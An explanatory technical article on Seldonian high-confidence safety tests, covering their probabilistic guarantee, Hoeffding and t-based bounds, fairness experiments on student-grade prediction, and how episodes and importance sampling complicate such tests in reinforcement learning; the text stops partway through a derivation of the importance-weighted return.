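# High-confidence safety tests in supervised learning and in reinforcement learning

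## How a safety test works on independent data points

A high-confidence safety test is a statistical check that a machine learning algorithm runs on its own result before returning it. The user chooses a measure of harm, a limit on that measure, and a tolerable probability of error, often 5%. The algorithm sets aside part of its data and uses it to compute an upper bound on the harm its new model would do. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found.

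Researchers have built such tests for two branches of machine learning. In supervised learning, a model learns to predict an answer (a student's grades, say, or whether a tumor is malignant) from examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, which deals with sequences of decisions, the algorithm learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of situations, actions and rewards, and its return is the total reward, sometimes with later rewards discounted. The behavior policy is the policy that was used during the episodes.

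A safety test that needs a few thousand data points to approve a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, sometimes needs millions of episodes to approve a policy. The statistical reasoning is nearly the same in both cases, and most of the difference comes from the data. A stored example with a known answer can be used to score any model, including one devised after the example was collected. But an episode records what happened under the behavior policy, and a new policy would have produced different episodes.

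In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee, in general, that a learning algorithm will never cause undesirable behavior, and that its designer should limit the probability instead. They called algorithms with such a limit Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Their full version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), applied the framework to regression (predicting a number), classification, and a simulated insulin-dosing problem in reinforcement learning.

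### The guarantee

Write D for the data, a for the algorithm, and a(D) for the model that the algorithm returns when it runs on D. The function g measures the harm of a model, shifted so that zero marks the limit: a model θ is unsafe if g(θ) > 0 and safe otherwise. If the limit on harmful errors is 5%, then g(θ) is the model's true rate of harmful errors minus 0.05. A Seldonian algorithm satisfies

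Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the tolerated probability of failure.

The data D are the only random quantity in this statement, so the probability applies to the whole procedure. A particular model's true error rate is fixed and is either above the limit or not, so it makes no sense to say that the model has a 95% probability of being safe. Thomas and colleagues explain that if one drew many complete data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ% of the runs would return an unsafe model.

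The limit on harm is separate from δ, though readers often confuse the two, particularly when the harm is itself a probability. Suppose a tumor classifier may call a malignant tumor benign at most 0.1% of the time. That limit is a rate across patients and is part of g. If δ is 0.05, where δ is a probability across data sets, the hospital could end up with a classifier that misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumors in up to one run in twenty.

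The guarantee does not restrict how severe failures can be, so an unsafe model may exceed the limit slightly or grossly. It also does not ensure that at most 5% of *released* models are unsafe. If the algorithm answers No Solution Found in 900 of 1,000 runs and releases 100 models, 50 of them unsafe, then unsafe releases make up 5% of all runs. The guarantee with δ = 0.05 holds, although half of the released models are unsafe. This matters most when the candidates tend to be poor and few pass the test. The function g covers only harm that someone has specified, and Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not deal with undesirable behavior the user never considered.

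A user can also impose several constraints, each with its own g and δ. The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, so two constraints that each hold with 95% probability may not both hold with 95% probability unless the user combines them into one.

Guarantees on *expected* loss have become common in recent work, and comparing them with Seldonian guarantees makes δ easier to understand. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy may move away from a safe one and guarantees that the expected loss stays within a tolerance α. The expectation averages over both the draw of the calibration data and future cases. Suppose a procedure yields a model with 2% harm on half of all data sets and one with 8% harm on the other half. Its average harm is 5%, which satisfies an expected-loss guarantee at α = 5%, but it fails a Seldonian guarantee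 with a 5% limit and δ = 0.05 because half of its runs exceed the limit. Conversely, a Seldonian algorithm may in principle return a model at the 5% limit in 95% of runs and a model that always does harm in the rest, which fails the expected-loss guarantee with an average of 9.75%. The high-probability guarantee is probably more useful to somebody who will train a model once and deploy it. The expected-loss guarantee may fit better when there are many small deployments and losses average out.

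### From the data to a released model

The standard algorithm has four steps.

A safety test begins by splitting the data at random into selection data and safety data. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues put 20% into the selection data and 80% into the safety data. More selection data would give a better model to submit to the test, while more safety data would give a tighter bound on the model's harm. *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from Thomas's university, UMass Amherst, lists how best to divide the data as an open problem.

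Next, the algorithm uses the selection data to choose one model, the candidate. It can use any search method, but a sensible one looks for a model that performs well and also seems likely to pass the test, because a candidate chosen for performance alone will often fail.

In the third step, the safety test, the algorithm applies the candidate to the safety data and computes a number U that exceeds the candidate's true g with probability at least 1 − δ.

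If U ≤ 0, the algorithm releases the candidate. If U > 0, it returns No Solution Found. The candidate may still be safe, with too little data to show it. The user may also have set requirements that no model can meet, since some definitions of fairness contradict each other on a given population. A properly working algorithm should then return No Solution Found nearly every time. In most applications this result is harmless because an existing procedure can continue. Thomas and colleagues concede that the approach may not be viable where there is no such fallback and someone must act on a new model.

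An algorithm that always returns No Solution Found satisfies the guarantee but is useless. Evaluations must therefore report both how often an algorithm returns a model and how often the returned model is unsafe.

The proof that the failure probability is at most δ takes only a few lines. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, give one for RobinHood, an algorithm that enforces fairness constraints on one-step decisions, and the same reasoning covers the algorithm above. Suppose that a run returns something unsafe. No Solution Found counts as safe by definition, so the run must have released the candidate, θc. It does that only if U ≤ 0. But θc is unsafe, so g(θc) > 0 ≥ U. An unsafe release can therefore happen only when the candidate's true harm exceeds its own upper bound, and

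Pr( g(a(D)) > 0 ) ≤ Pr( g(θc) > U ) ≤ δ.

The last inequality depends on the data split. Given any fixed selection data, the candidate is one fixed model, and the safety data were not used to choose it. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ, as it would for any model chosen in advance. Because this is true for any selection data, it is also true on average over them.

The argument holds for any type of model and any quality of search. A poor search produces poor candidates, so the algorithm often returns No Solution Found, but the failure probability still cannot exceed δ. The argument would fail if the search used the safety data, because it would then tend to select models that happened to look safe on those points. Thomas and colleagues note that if an algorithm may return any model that passes a test at level δ on the same data, the probability of an unsafe result can reach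 δ times the number of models. With δ = 0.05 and twenty models, that limit is 100%.

### Why stored points can score any model

In supervised learning, the bound U used in the safety test comes from a simple average.

Each point in the safety data consists of some inputs and a known answer. To test a candidate, the algorithm feeds it the inputs, compares its prediction with the answer, and records a number. For a limit of 5% on harmful errors, the number is 1 − 0.05 if the candidate made a harmful error and 0 − 0.05 if it did not. The average of this number over the population is g(θc), the quantity that the test has to bound, so each number is an unbiased estimate of g(θc). The numbers are also independent, because the points are independent draws and the candidate did not depend on them. With a thousand safety points, the mean of the thousand numbers is a much better estimate than any one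 of them.

The same thousand points would work equally well for testing any other candidate, because a student's exam scores and later grades don't depend on which model is used to predict one from the other. The candidate's resemblance to earlier models doesn't matter either. A radically new classifier still makes either zero or one harmful error per point, and the uncertainty about its error rate shrinks with the number of points just as it would for a slight variation on an old classifier.

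The user can also define harm relative to a current model. For each data point, the algorithm then records 1 if the candidate's prediction would count as an undesirable outcome and 0 otherwise, and subtracts the same indicator for the current model. The mean of these differences estimates how much the candidate would raise or lower the frequency of undesirable outcomes.

This test works only if each stored data point shows whether a prediction would be harmful. Exam records meet this condition, but a bank's loan records meet it only partly, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The condition almost never holds in reinforcement learning, where, according to UMass Amherst, one cannot "apply the solution to the data." A new policy would take different actions and meet different situations, so its harm has to be inferred from episodes that another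 policy produced, usually by giving each episode an importance weight.

### Two upper bounds and a worked example

With m safety points, let mean stand for the average of the m recorded numbers. Two formulas for U dominate the literature. The first uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963:

U = mean + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

Here b is the range of the recorded numbers, the largest possible value minus the smallest. Hoeffding's bound requires only that the numbers be independent and stay within that range, whatever their distribution. It holds for any m, which makes it an exact bound.

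The other formula comes from Student's t-test:

U = mean + ( s / √m ) · t(1−δ, m−1)

where s is the standard deviation of the recorded numbers and t(1−δ, m−1) is a percentile of the t distribution, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and large m. This formula assumes that the mean of the numbers follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem that is roughly true for large samples, but it is rarely true exactly, so the bound is approximate.

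Suppose the limit on harmful errors is 5%, δ is 0.05, and the candidate makes harmful errors on 3% of the safety data. Each point counts as 1 if the candidate makes a harmful error on it and 0 otherwise, so b = 1. The easiest approach is to bound the error rate itself and compare that bound with 5%.

With 4,000 safety points, Hoeffding's margin is √(3.00 / 8,000), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the upper bound is 4.9% and the candidate passes. With 1,000 points, the margin doubles to 3.9 points, the upper bound is 6.9%, and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. The candidate passes on the same 1,000 points if the test uses the t bound instead. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 3% rate is about 0.17, so the margin is 1.65 × 0.17 / √1,000, or 0.9 points, and the upper bound is 3.9%.

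The gap arises because Hoeffding's formula doesn't use the standard deviation. The formula has to hold even for the most variable outcome in the range, a fair coin flip between the two extremes, and a rare error varies much less than that. In this example, a model whose true error rate is just above 5% would pass the 4,000-point Hoeffding test less than once in ten million runs, although the user was willing to accept one in twenty.

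The t bound can err in the other direction, passing unsafe models too often. With 50 safety points, a model passes if it makes no harmful errors, because the standard deviation is zero and so is the margin. A single error raises the bound to about 5.4%, above the 5% limit, and the model fails. But a model with a true error rate just above 5% makes no errors on 50 points about 7.7% of the time, so the test's real failure probability is 7.7% instead of the 5% the user asked for. With 1,000 points, it is roughly 6%. The gap shrinks as data accumulate and is largest when harm is rare and samples are small, as in many safety problems.

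Algorithms therefore fall into two classes. A Seldonian algorithm satisfies the guarantee, typically through an exact bound such as Hoeffding's. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm relies on a reasonable but false assumption such as normality, so its failure probability is at most *approximately* δ. Thomas and colleagues insist that designers keep the two classes distinct. Adding the condition "for normally distributed means" does not make an algorithm that uses the t-test Seldonian, because real means are only nearly normal. They still defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms because high-risk medical research also relies on the t-test.

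Hoeffding's formula also shows how the amount of data needed depends on the gap between the candidate's observed rate and the limit, on δ, and on the range b. In the example the gap is 2 percentage points, and the margin fits into it once m reaches 3,745. Halving the gap would quadruple the requirement. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it only to about 8,600 data points. The range b matters far more, because the requirement grows with its square. If each record could take values from 0 to 30 rather than from 0 to 1, the same gap would require almost 3.4 million records. No classifier's error indicator has such a range, but the importance-weighted returns of reinforcement learning easily can.

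An experiment on synthetic data shows how much more data an exact bound can need. Thomas and colleagues generated job applicants from two groups, gave each a number for résumé quality and another for true aptitude, and fitted a straight line to predict aptitude from the résumé. The constraint was that the mean prediction error, meaning how much the line overrates people on average, could differ between the groups by at most 0.1, with δ = 0.05. They ran 200 trials at each data size. The version with Hoeffding's bound never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed around 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials. The version with the t bound needed around 10,000 and still broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials. Both predicted aptitude somewhat less accurately than ordinary least squares, as expected when the most accurate line is itself discriminatory.

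### Bounds on a formula

Many definitions of harm are not simple averages. For example, under a long-standing American rule of thumb for hiring, the selection rate of one group should be at least 80% of the other's. This rule uses a ratio of two rates, which cannot be estimated without bias from a single applicant, so the tests above do not apply directly.

Stephen Giguere's solution is to bound each part of the formula and then combine the bounds. The user types a formula built from base quantities that do have unbiased estimates, such as the false positive rate among men. *AI Safety*, the UMass Amherst group's plain-language account of its work, gives the example of limiting the absolute difference between men's and women's false negative rates to 0.1. The algorithm parses the formula into a tree with the base quantities at the bottom. It computes a confidence interval for each base quantity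 and uses interval arithmetic to carry the intervals up the tree. For instance, the upper end of the interval for a difference is the upper end of the first quantity's interval minus the lower end of the second's. The upper end of the interval at the top of the tree is the bound U.

The intervals must all hold at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide δ among them. If each of d intervals fails with probability at most δ/d, then the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

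Suppose the safety data contain 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and the candidate gives a positive prediction to 62% of the men and 55% of the women. Each rate needs a lower and an upper bound, so there are four bounds, each with an error probability of 0.05/4. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 3.3 percentage points. The interval for men runs from 58.7% to 65.3%, and the interval for women from 51.7% to 58.3%.

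If the constraint allows the two rates to differ by at most 15 points, the candidate passes, because the largest difference compatible with the intervals is 65.3 − 51.7 = 13.6 points. On the same data, the candidate fails the 80% rule. The observed ratio is 0.89, but the lowest ratio compatible with the intervals is 51.7/65.3, or 0.79. The candidate would probably pass with more data.

Interval arithmetic assumes that every base quantity is at the least favorable end of its interval at once, so the combined bound tends to be loose, especially for long formulas. If the interval for a denominator includes zero, the quotient has no finite bound and the candidate cannot pass. But interval arithmetic also lets users choose their own definition of fairness, without the algorithm's designer having to know it in advance.

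### Predicting students' grades

The main supervised experiments of Thomas and colleagues use records of 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. Each record contains nine entrance exam scores, the student's gender, and the mean grade over the first three semesters on a scale from 0 to 4. A university could use predictions of this mean grade to screen applicants, so a systematic bias in them would matter.

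In the regression experiment, the models predicted the grade from the nine scores. Gender was not an input and was used only in the constraint, which required the mean prediction errors for women and men to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05. A model may predict higher grades for one group if that group earns them, but it may not overrate one group and underrate the other. To get independent estimates, the algorithm pairs each woman in the safety data with a man and records the difference between their prediction errors. Because either group's mean error could be the larger, it runs two one-sided tests at δ/2 each.

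Thomas and colleagues compared their t-based algorithm with three standard methods and a penalty method. The penalty method adds the size of the gap, multiplied by a weight λ, to the quantity that the regression minimizes. They also ran the t-based algorithm with the same penalties built in. They trained every method on all students but one, predicted the grade of the student left out, and repeated this for each student.

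| Method | Mean error for women minus mean error for men (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Least squares regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Penalty only, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Penalty only, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Safety test | 0.03 |
| Safety test and penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Safety test and penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The standard methods underrated women relative to men by more than a quarter of a grade point. All three versions with a safety test kept the gap within 0.05, with a slightly larger squared error, and none of them ever returned No Solution Found. The penalty with λ = 1 did nearly as well without a safety test, but λ = 0.1 had almost no effect, and the right λ isn't known beforehand. A badly chosen λ did no harm when the safety test was in place.

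The guarantee behind the table is the approximate, quasi-Seldonian one, because an exact bound could not have produced this result. If predictions stay on the 0-to-4 scale, the difference between two prediction errors can range from −8 to 8, a range of 16. Even with equal numbers of men and women in the safety data, Hoeffding's margin would be about 0.17, more than three times the permitted gap. The table is also weak evidence on whether the failure probability is below 5%. Any two of the 43,303 training sets share all but one student each, so the runs amount to examining a single data set many times.

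The classification experiment is a better check on δ. The task was to predict whether a student's mean grade would reach 3.0, and Thomas and colleagues imposed five definitions of fairness, one at a time:

- Disparate impact: the lower of the two groups' rates of positive predictions is at least 80% of the higher.
- Demographic parity: the rates of positive predictions differ by at most 0.15.
- Equal opportunity: the false negative rates differ by at most 0.2.
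- Predictive equality: the false positive rates differ by at most 0.2.
- Equalized odds: a combined limit of 0.35 on the gaps in false negative and false positive rates.

The experiment consisted of 250 trials for each amount of training data. Each trial trained a classifier on a fresh sample of the student records and tested it on a larger sample drawn from the remaining students. The experiment compared a Seldonian algorithm using Hoeffding's bound and a quasi-Seldonian algorithm using the t bound against ordinary classifiers and two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

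Both versions with a safety test broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials, for all five definitions and at every data size. The ordinary classifiers usually broke it at every size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each failed under at least one definition, and with small training sets they often failed even under the definitions they were built for. With little data, the versions with a safety test frequently returned No Solution Found, and in some settings their accuracy was low. With enough data, they returned classifiers about as accurate as the best of the others.

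The comparison of failure rates somewhat favors the safety test, because an answer of No Solution Found counts as a success and the competing methods could not abstain. Fairlearn also had to enforce equalized odds in place of three of the definitions, because the available code did not support them. Still, the ability to abstain is central to a safety test. The result that bears on the guarantee is a failure rate below δ for every definition and data size, and it does not depend on the competing methods.

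Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, part of the documentation for a software toolkit hosted at the same university, later repeated the experiment with 50 trials per data size, a different search method, and a demographic parity limit of 0.2. The only Seldonian algorithm it tested was the quasi-Seldonian one, which again satisfied all five constraints at every data size and needed slightly fewer points than in the original experiment to return a classifier reliably. A newer release of Fairlearn reached near-optimal accuracy with almost any amount of data, which the old release never did, but it still violated the disparate impact constraint with high probability at most sample sizes.

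## What changes when the data are episodes

Episodes differ from independent data points in two ways. The steps within an episode influence one another, so a test cannot treat them as independent samples. An episode also contains only the consequences of the actions that the behavior policy took, so it does not directly show what another policy would have caused. A test can handle the dependence by counting each episode, rather than each step, as one sample. Partial feedback, the second problem, is harder to handle, and it arises even when every data point is independent.

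### Counting episodes instead of steps

At each step, the policy receives an observation of the situation and chooses an action. The environment then produces a reward and moves to a new situation that depends on that action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that laid much of the groundwork for these tests, assumes that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and that the next one starts afresh in an unchanged environment. A mistake at step 3 can spoil steps 4 to 50 but has no effect on the next episode, so episodes are independent of one another even though the steps within an episode are not.

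Medical statisticians face the same problem when they study patients grouped by clinic. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* describes their usual correction, the design effect:

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of observations in each group, and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same group. The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, with a within-episode correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 50,000 steps carry as much information as about 4,600 independent ones. That number would range from 50,000 at a correlation of 0 to 1,000 at a correlation of 1. In long episodes, even a tiny correlation greatly increases standard errors. With 1,000 steps per episode and a correlation of 0.01, they are 3.3 times as large as they would be if the steps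 were independent.

A safety test that treats steps from the same episode as independent will approve unsafe policies too often. Suppose that at most 5% of steps may be harmful, and that 4.8% were harmful in 1,000 episodes run with the policy being tested. If the test treats the 50,000 steps as independent, the t formula gives a margin of 0.16 percentage points and an upper bound just below 5%, so the policy passes. The correct margin is √10.8 times as large, which raises the bound to 5.3%, so the policy should fail. A policy with a true rate just above 5% would pass the naive test about 31% of the time, although the user wanted such policies to pass at most 5% of the time.

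Errors of this size occur in practice. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports that earlier versions of its own analysis treated hundreds of thousands of lines of code as independent observations. Grouping the lines by software project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide. The p-value for the effect of writing code at night rose from below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.22. The paper recommends grouping by the coarsest unit whose members share events, and in reinforcement learning that unit is sometimes larger than an episode. If a hospital pools many episodes from each of several patients, and the patients differ, it may have to treat each patient as one observation. The insulin experiment of Thomas and colleagues avoids this problem because each episode is one day in the life of the same simulated person, and the policy is meant only for that person.

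A safety test can account for correlation within episodes without estimating it. The test computes one number per episode, such as the share of harmful steps, and applies the formulas for U to those numbers, whose spread already reflects the correlation. Another option is to keep the steps as data and adjust the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language-model tests with groups of related questions, but the adjustment is unreliable when there are few groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, the customary minimum is about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% error rate is actually 8% to 12%.

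Hoeffding's bound does not get tighter when episodes are longer. If each of 1,000 episodes yields one share between 0 and 1, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, the same as for 1,000 single data points. The bound has to hold even if all the steps in an episode turn out alike, so its margin does not shrink when the correlation between steps is below 1.

### Partial feedback in a single step

The shortest possible episode has one situation, one action and one reward, a setting researchers call a contextual bandit. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe its data as triples of a context, an action chosen by a fixed policy, and the resulting reward. According to the notes, the simplest strategy is to choose whatever scores best on past data, but this works only if the learner observes the reward of every action in every round. Supervised data meet this condition, but bandit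 data include only the reward of the action taken.

Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of mild and severe cases and treats them with drug A or drug B. Drug B causes a dangerous side effect in 2% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, so a new policy of giving B to everyone would harm 6% of patients. The clinic's current policy gives B to 18% of mild cases and 2% of severe ones. Out of 1,000 records, about 900 concern drug A and contain no information on what B would have done. The other 100 cover about 90 mild cases and 10 severe ones, so their expected rate of side effects is only 2.8%.

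Suppose the limit is 5% and a test with the t bound scores the new policy directly on the records for drug B. With 100 records, it would wrongly approve the policy slightly less than half the time. With 1,000, the upper bound would typically be about 3.7%, and the test would almost always approve the policy. More data would therefore make the mistake more likely. The mistake arises because the current policy determined which outcomes the clinic could observe. Changing what counts as one sample doesn't help, because the patients are already independent. The clinic can correct for the current policy's influence if it knows the 18% and 2% probabilities, which importance weights use to give the rare severe cases more weight.

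Metevier and colleagues built RobinHood for data of this kind and tested it on lending, criminal recidivism and a tutoring system. RobinHood uses importance-weighted estimates where a supervised algorithm would score the candidate directly. The rest of the procedure, including the data split and the interval arithmetic on a user's formula, is the same.

Their lending example also shows how partial feedback complicates definitions of fairness. The false negatives are the refused applicants who would have repaid. The bank can estimate their number only if similar applicants had some chance of approval, so that some received loans and repaid. Metevier and colleagues assume that the bank has unbiased estimates of the false negative rates.

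*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large data sets with many variables and that its high-probability guarantee may severely reduce performance. These criticisms concern the difficulty of finding a good policy that passes the safety test, and don't cast doubt on the policies that do pass.

The longer an episode is, the more possible outcomes its record leaves out. If a new policy departs from the recorded actions at step 3, the record lacks the reward and all the later situations that would have followed. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ action sequences, and a stored episode contains the result of one.

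### What a record must contain

The Seldonian Toolkit, a software package for building Seldonian algorithms, stores five items for each step:

- the number of the episode, which marks where one independent unit ends and the next begins
- the observation on which the policy acted
- the action
- the reward, to which the user can add further rewards that measure safety
- the probability with which the behavior policy chose that action.

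Supervised data have no counterpart to the last item. An organization that logged only what its system did must estimate the probabilities afterwards, and the guarantee then also depends on that estimate. The recorded observation must include everything that influenced the choice. If the clinic's doctors also considered how frail a patient looked but didn't record it, then 18% and 2% are averages over patients of differing frailty, and weights based on them can give misleading results.

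Thomas's method doesn't need a model of how the environment moves from one state to the next, and it remains valid when the state is only partly observed.

The toolkit's introductory example uses 1,000 episodes from a three-by-three grid, in which the behavior policy moves in each of four directions with probability 0.25. The program assigns 400 whole episodes to the selection data and 600 to the safety data. If it split the data by step instead, parts of the same episode would be in both sets, and the safety data would no longer be independent of the candidate.

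Because all of these data require a behavior policy, the toolkit can only improve on policies already in use and cannot produce the first policy for an application. A supervised algorithm, however, can train a university's first predictor of grades, provided that past students' scores and grades are on file.

### Harm over a whole episode

The user also has to decide what makes an episode harmful and whether to set the limit per step or per episode. The choice matters because the same per-step risk can produce very different shares of episodes that contain harm. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of harm. If the steps are independent, a 50-step episode contains at least one harmful step with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If they are dependent, the figure could be as low as 1%, when harmful steps always fill entire episodes, or as high as 50%, when no episode contains more than one.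 To keep harm to 1% of episodes with independent steps, the per-step risk would have to be about 0.02%.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that carry out long tasks. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) counts a task as unsafe once the agent has violated a safety constraint, even if someone later repairs the damage. If the risk of a violation at each opportunity, given none so far, is at least ε, then the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the opportunities are not independent. Here n counts only safety-critical opportunities, which may be much fewer than the agent's steps. For example, an agent that takes 50 steps but has only five chances to delete the wrong file, with a 1% risk each time, will do so in about 5% of tasks.

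The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends basing release decisions in high-risk fields on whole episodes, because the harm usually comes from a completed workflow, a stretch of driving or a clinical recommendation. It also recommends reporting where in an episode the violations occur. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unsafe behavior by agents, labels each episode with an overall verdict and a list of the risky steps with the type of risk. A safety test needs only the verdict, but the list helps developers find the cause.

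Harm can also be a matter of degree. In the insulin experiment, the measure was how much low blood sugar occurred during the day, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels. A graded measure distinguishes a bad day from a disastrous one, but if it adds up harm over many steps, its range grows with the length of the episode, whereas a yes-or-no label always has a range of 1. One of Thomas's test problems is a four-by-four grid with at most 100 steps and rewards between −10 and 10, for which Thomas derives simple limits on the return of −1,000 and 109. Hoeffding's bound is so sensitive to the range that such a measure can make the bound loose even before any weighting.

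### Comparing a new policy with the current one

For reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues define harm relative to the policy already in use:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

H is an episode, θ₀ is the current policy and θ is the new one. The function r′ scores each episode, with lower scores for worse behavior. The simplest choice is −1 if something undesirable happened and 0 otherwise. Then g(θ) is the probability of harm under the new policy minus the probability under the current one. If harm occurs in 4% of episodes under the current policy and 6% under the new one, then g(θ) = −0.04 + 0.06 = 0.02, and the new policy is unsafe.

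When all the data come from the current policy, the unweighted average of the recorded scores estimates that policy's expected score, and only the new policy's expected score has to be estimated with importance weights. Each episode therefore gives one unbiased estimate of g(θ), which is the episode's score minus its importance-weighted score.

With a relative constraint, the user doesn't have to guess what rate of harm is achievable, because the current policy satisfies the constraint by definition, with g(θ₀) = 0. But the constraint also allows as much harm as the current policy causes. A user who wants an absolute limit can replace the current policy's expected score with a constant.

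The score r′ can differ from the reward that the algorithm tries to maximize. Thomas's dissertation called an algorithm safe if, with high confidence, every change it made to the policy improved the main return. Thomas and colleagues later objected that this covers only one definition of undesirable behavior and fails when the main objective conflicts with safety. Penalizing harm within the main objective isn't a reliable substitute for a separate safety test. In the insulin simulation, a standard algorithm whose objective penalized low blood sugar often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The algorithm with a safety test never did so in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with one to five months of data, or roughly 30 to 150 episodes.

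A safety test in reinforcement learning also requires less labeling than one for a classifier. UMass Amherst notes that in reinforcement learning the user only has to label the outcomes that occurred, for instance by marking the days when a patient's blood sugar fell too low. For a classifier, the user may have to judge every possible prediction for every data point, because a new classifier can make a prediction that no earlier one made. With 1,000 data points and ten categories, that could mean 10,000 judgments. Regression has infinitely many possible predictions, so the user has to supply a rule that labels them.

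This advantage follows from partial feedback. A test of a new policy changes how much each recorded outcome counts and never scores hypothetical outcomes, so one label per episode is enough to test every candidate. However, a kind of harm that never occurred under the behavior policy has no label, and reweighting cannot reveal it.

### Several policies, changing policies and unbroken streams

An organization that has revised its policy several times will have episodes from each version, which are still independent but no longer share one distribution. Thomas shows that they can be combined if each episode's weight uses the probabilities of the policy that produced it. Every importance-weighted return then has the same mean, the expected return of the new policy, although some vary far more than others. Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test can both be used on the combined data. Some other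 inequalities, including one by Anderson and Massart that works well with rare, very large values, require all the data to come from one behavior policy. Relative constraints need extra care, because a plain average over all the episodes measures the harm done by the mixture of past policies rather than by the current one.

Thomas's analysis also assumes that the behavior policies are fixed in advance. If the operator changes the policy in response to results, later episodes depend on earlier ones, and simple averages become biased. Suppose a drug harms half of all patients, and a clinic gives it to a second patient only if the first is unharmed. The observed harm rate is then 100% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4, and 0% with probability 1/4, so it averages 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%. If the clinic continued only after a harmful result, the average would be 37.5%.

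Importance weights can remove this bias if the log records the action probabilities used at each step and every action the new policy might take always had a nonzero probability. The mean of each weighted return, conditional on everything that happened earlier, then equals the new policy's expected return. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences and has the same formula.

A harder problem arises when the results also influence which policy is tested next. Thomas's Daedalus, an algorithm that repeatedly tests and replaces its own policy, deals with this by discarding its safety data whenever it accepts a new policy. A second version keeps the data to obtain tighter bounds. Thomas expects the bias from reusing the data to be small, but that version's guarantee strictly holds only until the first policy change.

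Some systems, such as the controller of a power grid, never start over. Thomas excludes them by requiring every episode to end within a fixed number of steps. An unbroken stream counts as one sample, however many steps it contains. With m = 1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 1.22 times the range of the measure, so no system can pass the test. Harm also has to be defined as a rate, such as violations per day or per thousand steps, because a violation becomes certain in the long run if the risk at each opportunity stays above some positive level.

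We can cut the stream into blocks, such as days, and treat them as episodes, but neighboring blocks are not quite independent. A real patient's blood sugar at midnight, for example, carries over into the next morning. Longer blocks weaken this link but leave fewer data points. Every block in the data also begins in a situation that the old policy brought about. A new policy that left the patient slightly worse off each night could therefore pass a test on one-day blocks and still do serious harm within a month.

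## Estimating a new policy from another policy's episodes

The clinic's 100 records for drug B in the previous section gave an expected side-effect rate of 2.8%, which was too low for a policy of giving B to everyone. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each record by 1 divided by the probability that the clinic would give that patient B, which was 18% for mild cases and 2% for severe ones. Each of the 90 mild records therefore gets a weight of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, and each of the 10 severe records gets 1/0.02, or 50. Each group then counts as 500 patients, which matches the population of 1,000, and the expected estimate is the true 6%.

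Importance sampling also works for whole episodes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits Precup, Sutton and Singh with first using it for off-policy evaluation, in 2000. It suits safety tests because each episode gives one unbiased estimate, just as each data point does in supervised learning.

### Why the weighted return is unbiased

Let π(a | o) be the probability that the new policy takes action a after observation o, and let β(a | o) be the same probability for the behavior policy. Suppose for now that the observation contains the full state of the environment. An episode H then has the probability

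Pr(H | π) = p(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · p(r₁, o₂ | o₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | o₂) · p(r₂, o₃ | o₂, a₂) · …

and so on up to step T. The factors written with p belong to the environment: how episodes begin, which rewards follow an action, and which situation comes next. Nobody knows these factors in most applications. But they are the same whichever policy is acting, so they cancel when we divide the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one:

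w(H) = Pr(H | π) / Pr(H | β) = [π(a₁ | o₁) / β(a₁ | o₁)] · … · [π(a_T | o_T) / β(a_T | o_T)]

This ratio is the importance weight. The probability that an episode stops at a given point also cancels, as *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes. The algorithm already has the new policy, so to compute the weight it needs only correct action probabilities from the log.

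Write G(H) for the return of an episode, or for any other score such as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The importance-weighted return is w(H) · G(H), and its mean over episodes from the old policy is

E[w(H) · G(H) | β] = Σ Pr(H | β) · [Pr(H | π) / Pr(H | β)] · G(H) = Σ Pr(H | π) · G(H) = E[G(H) | π]

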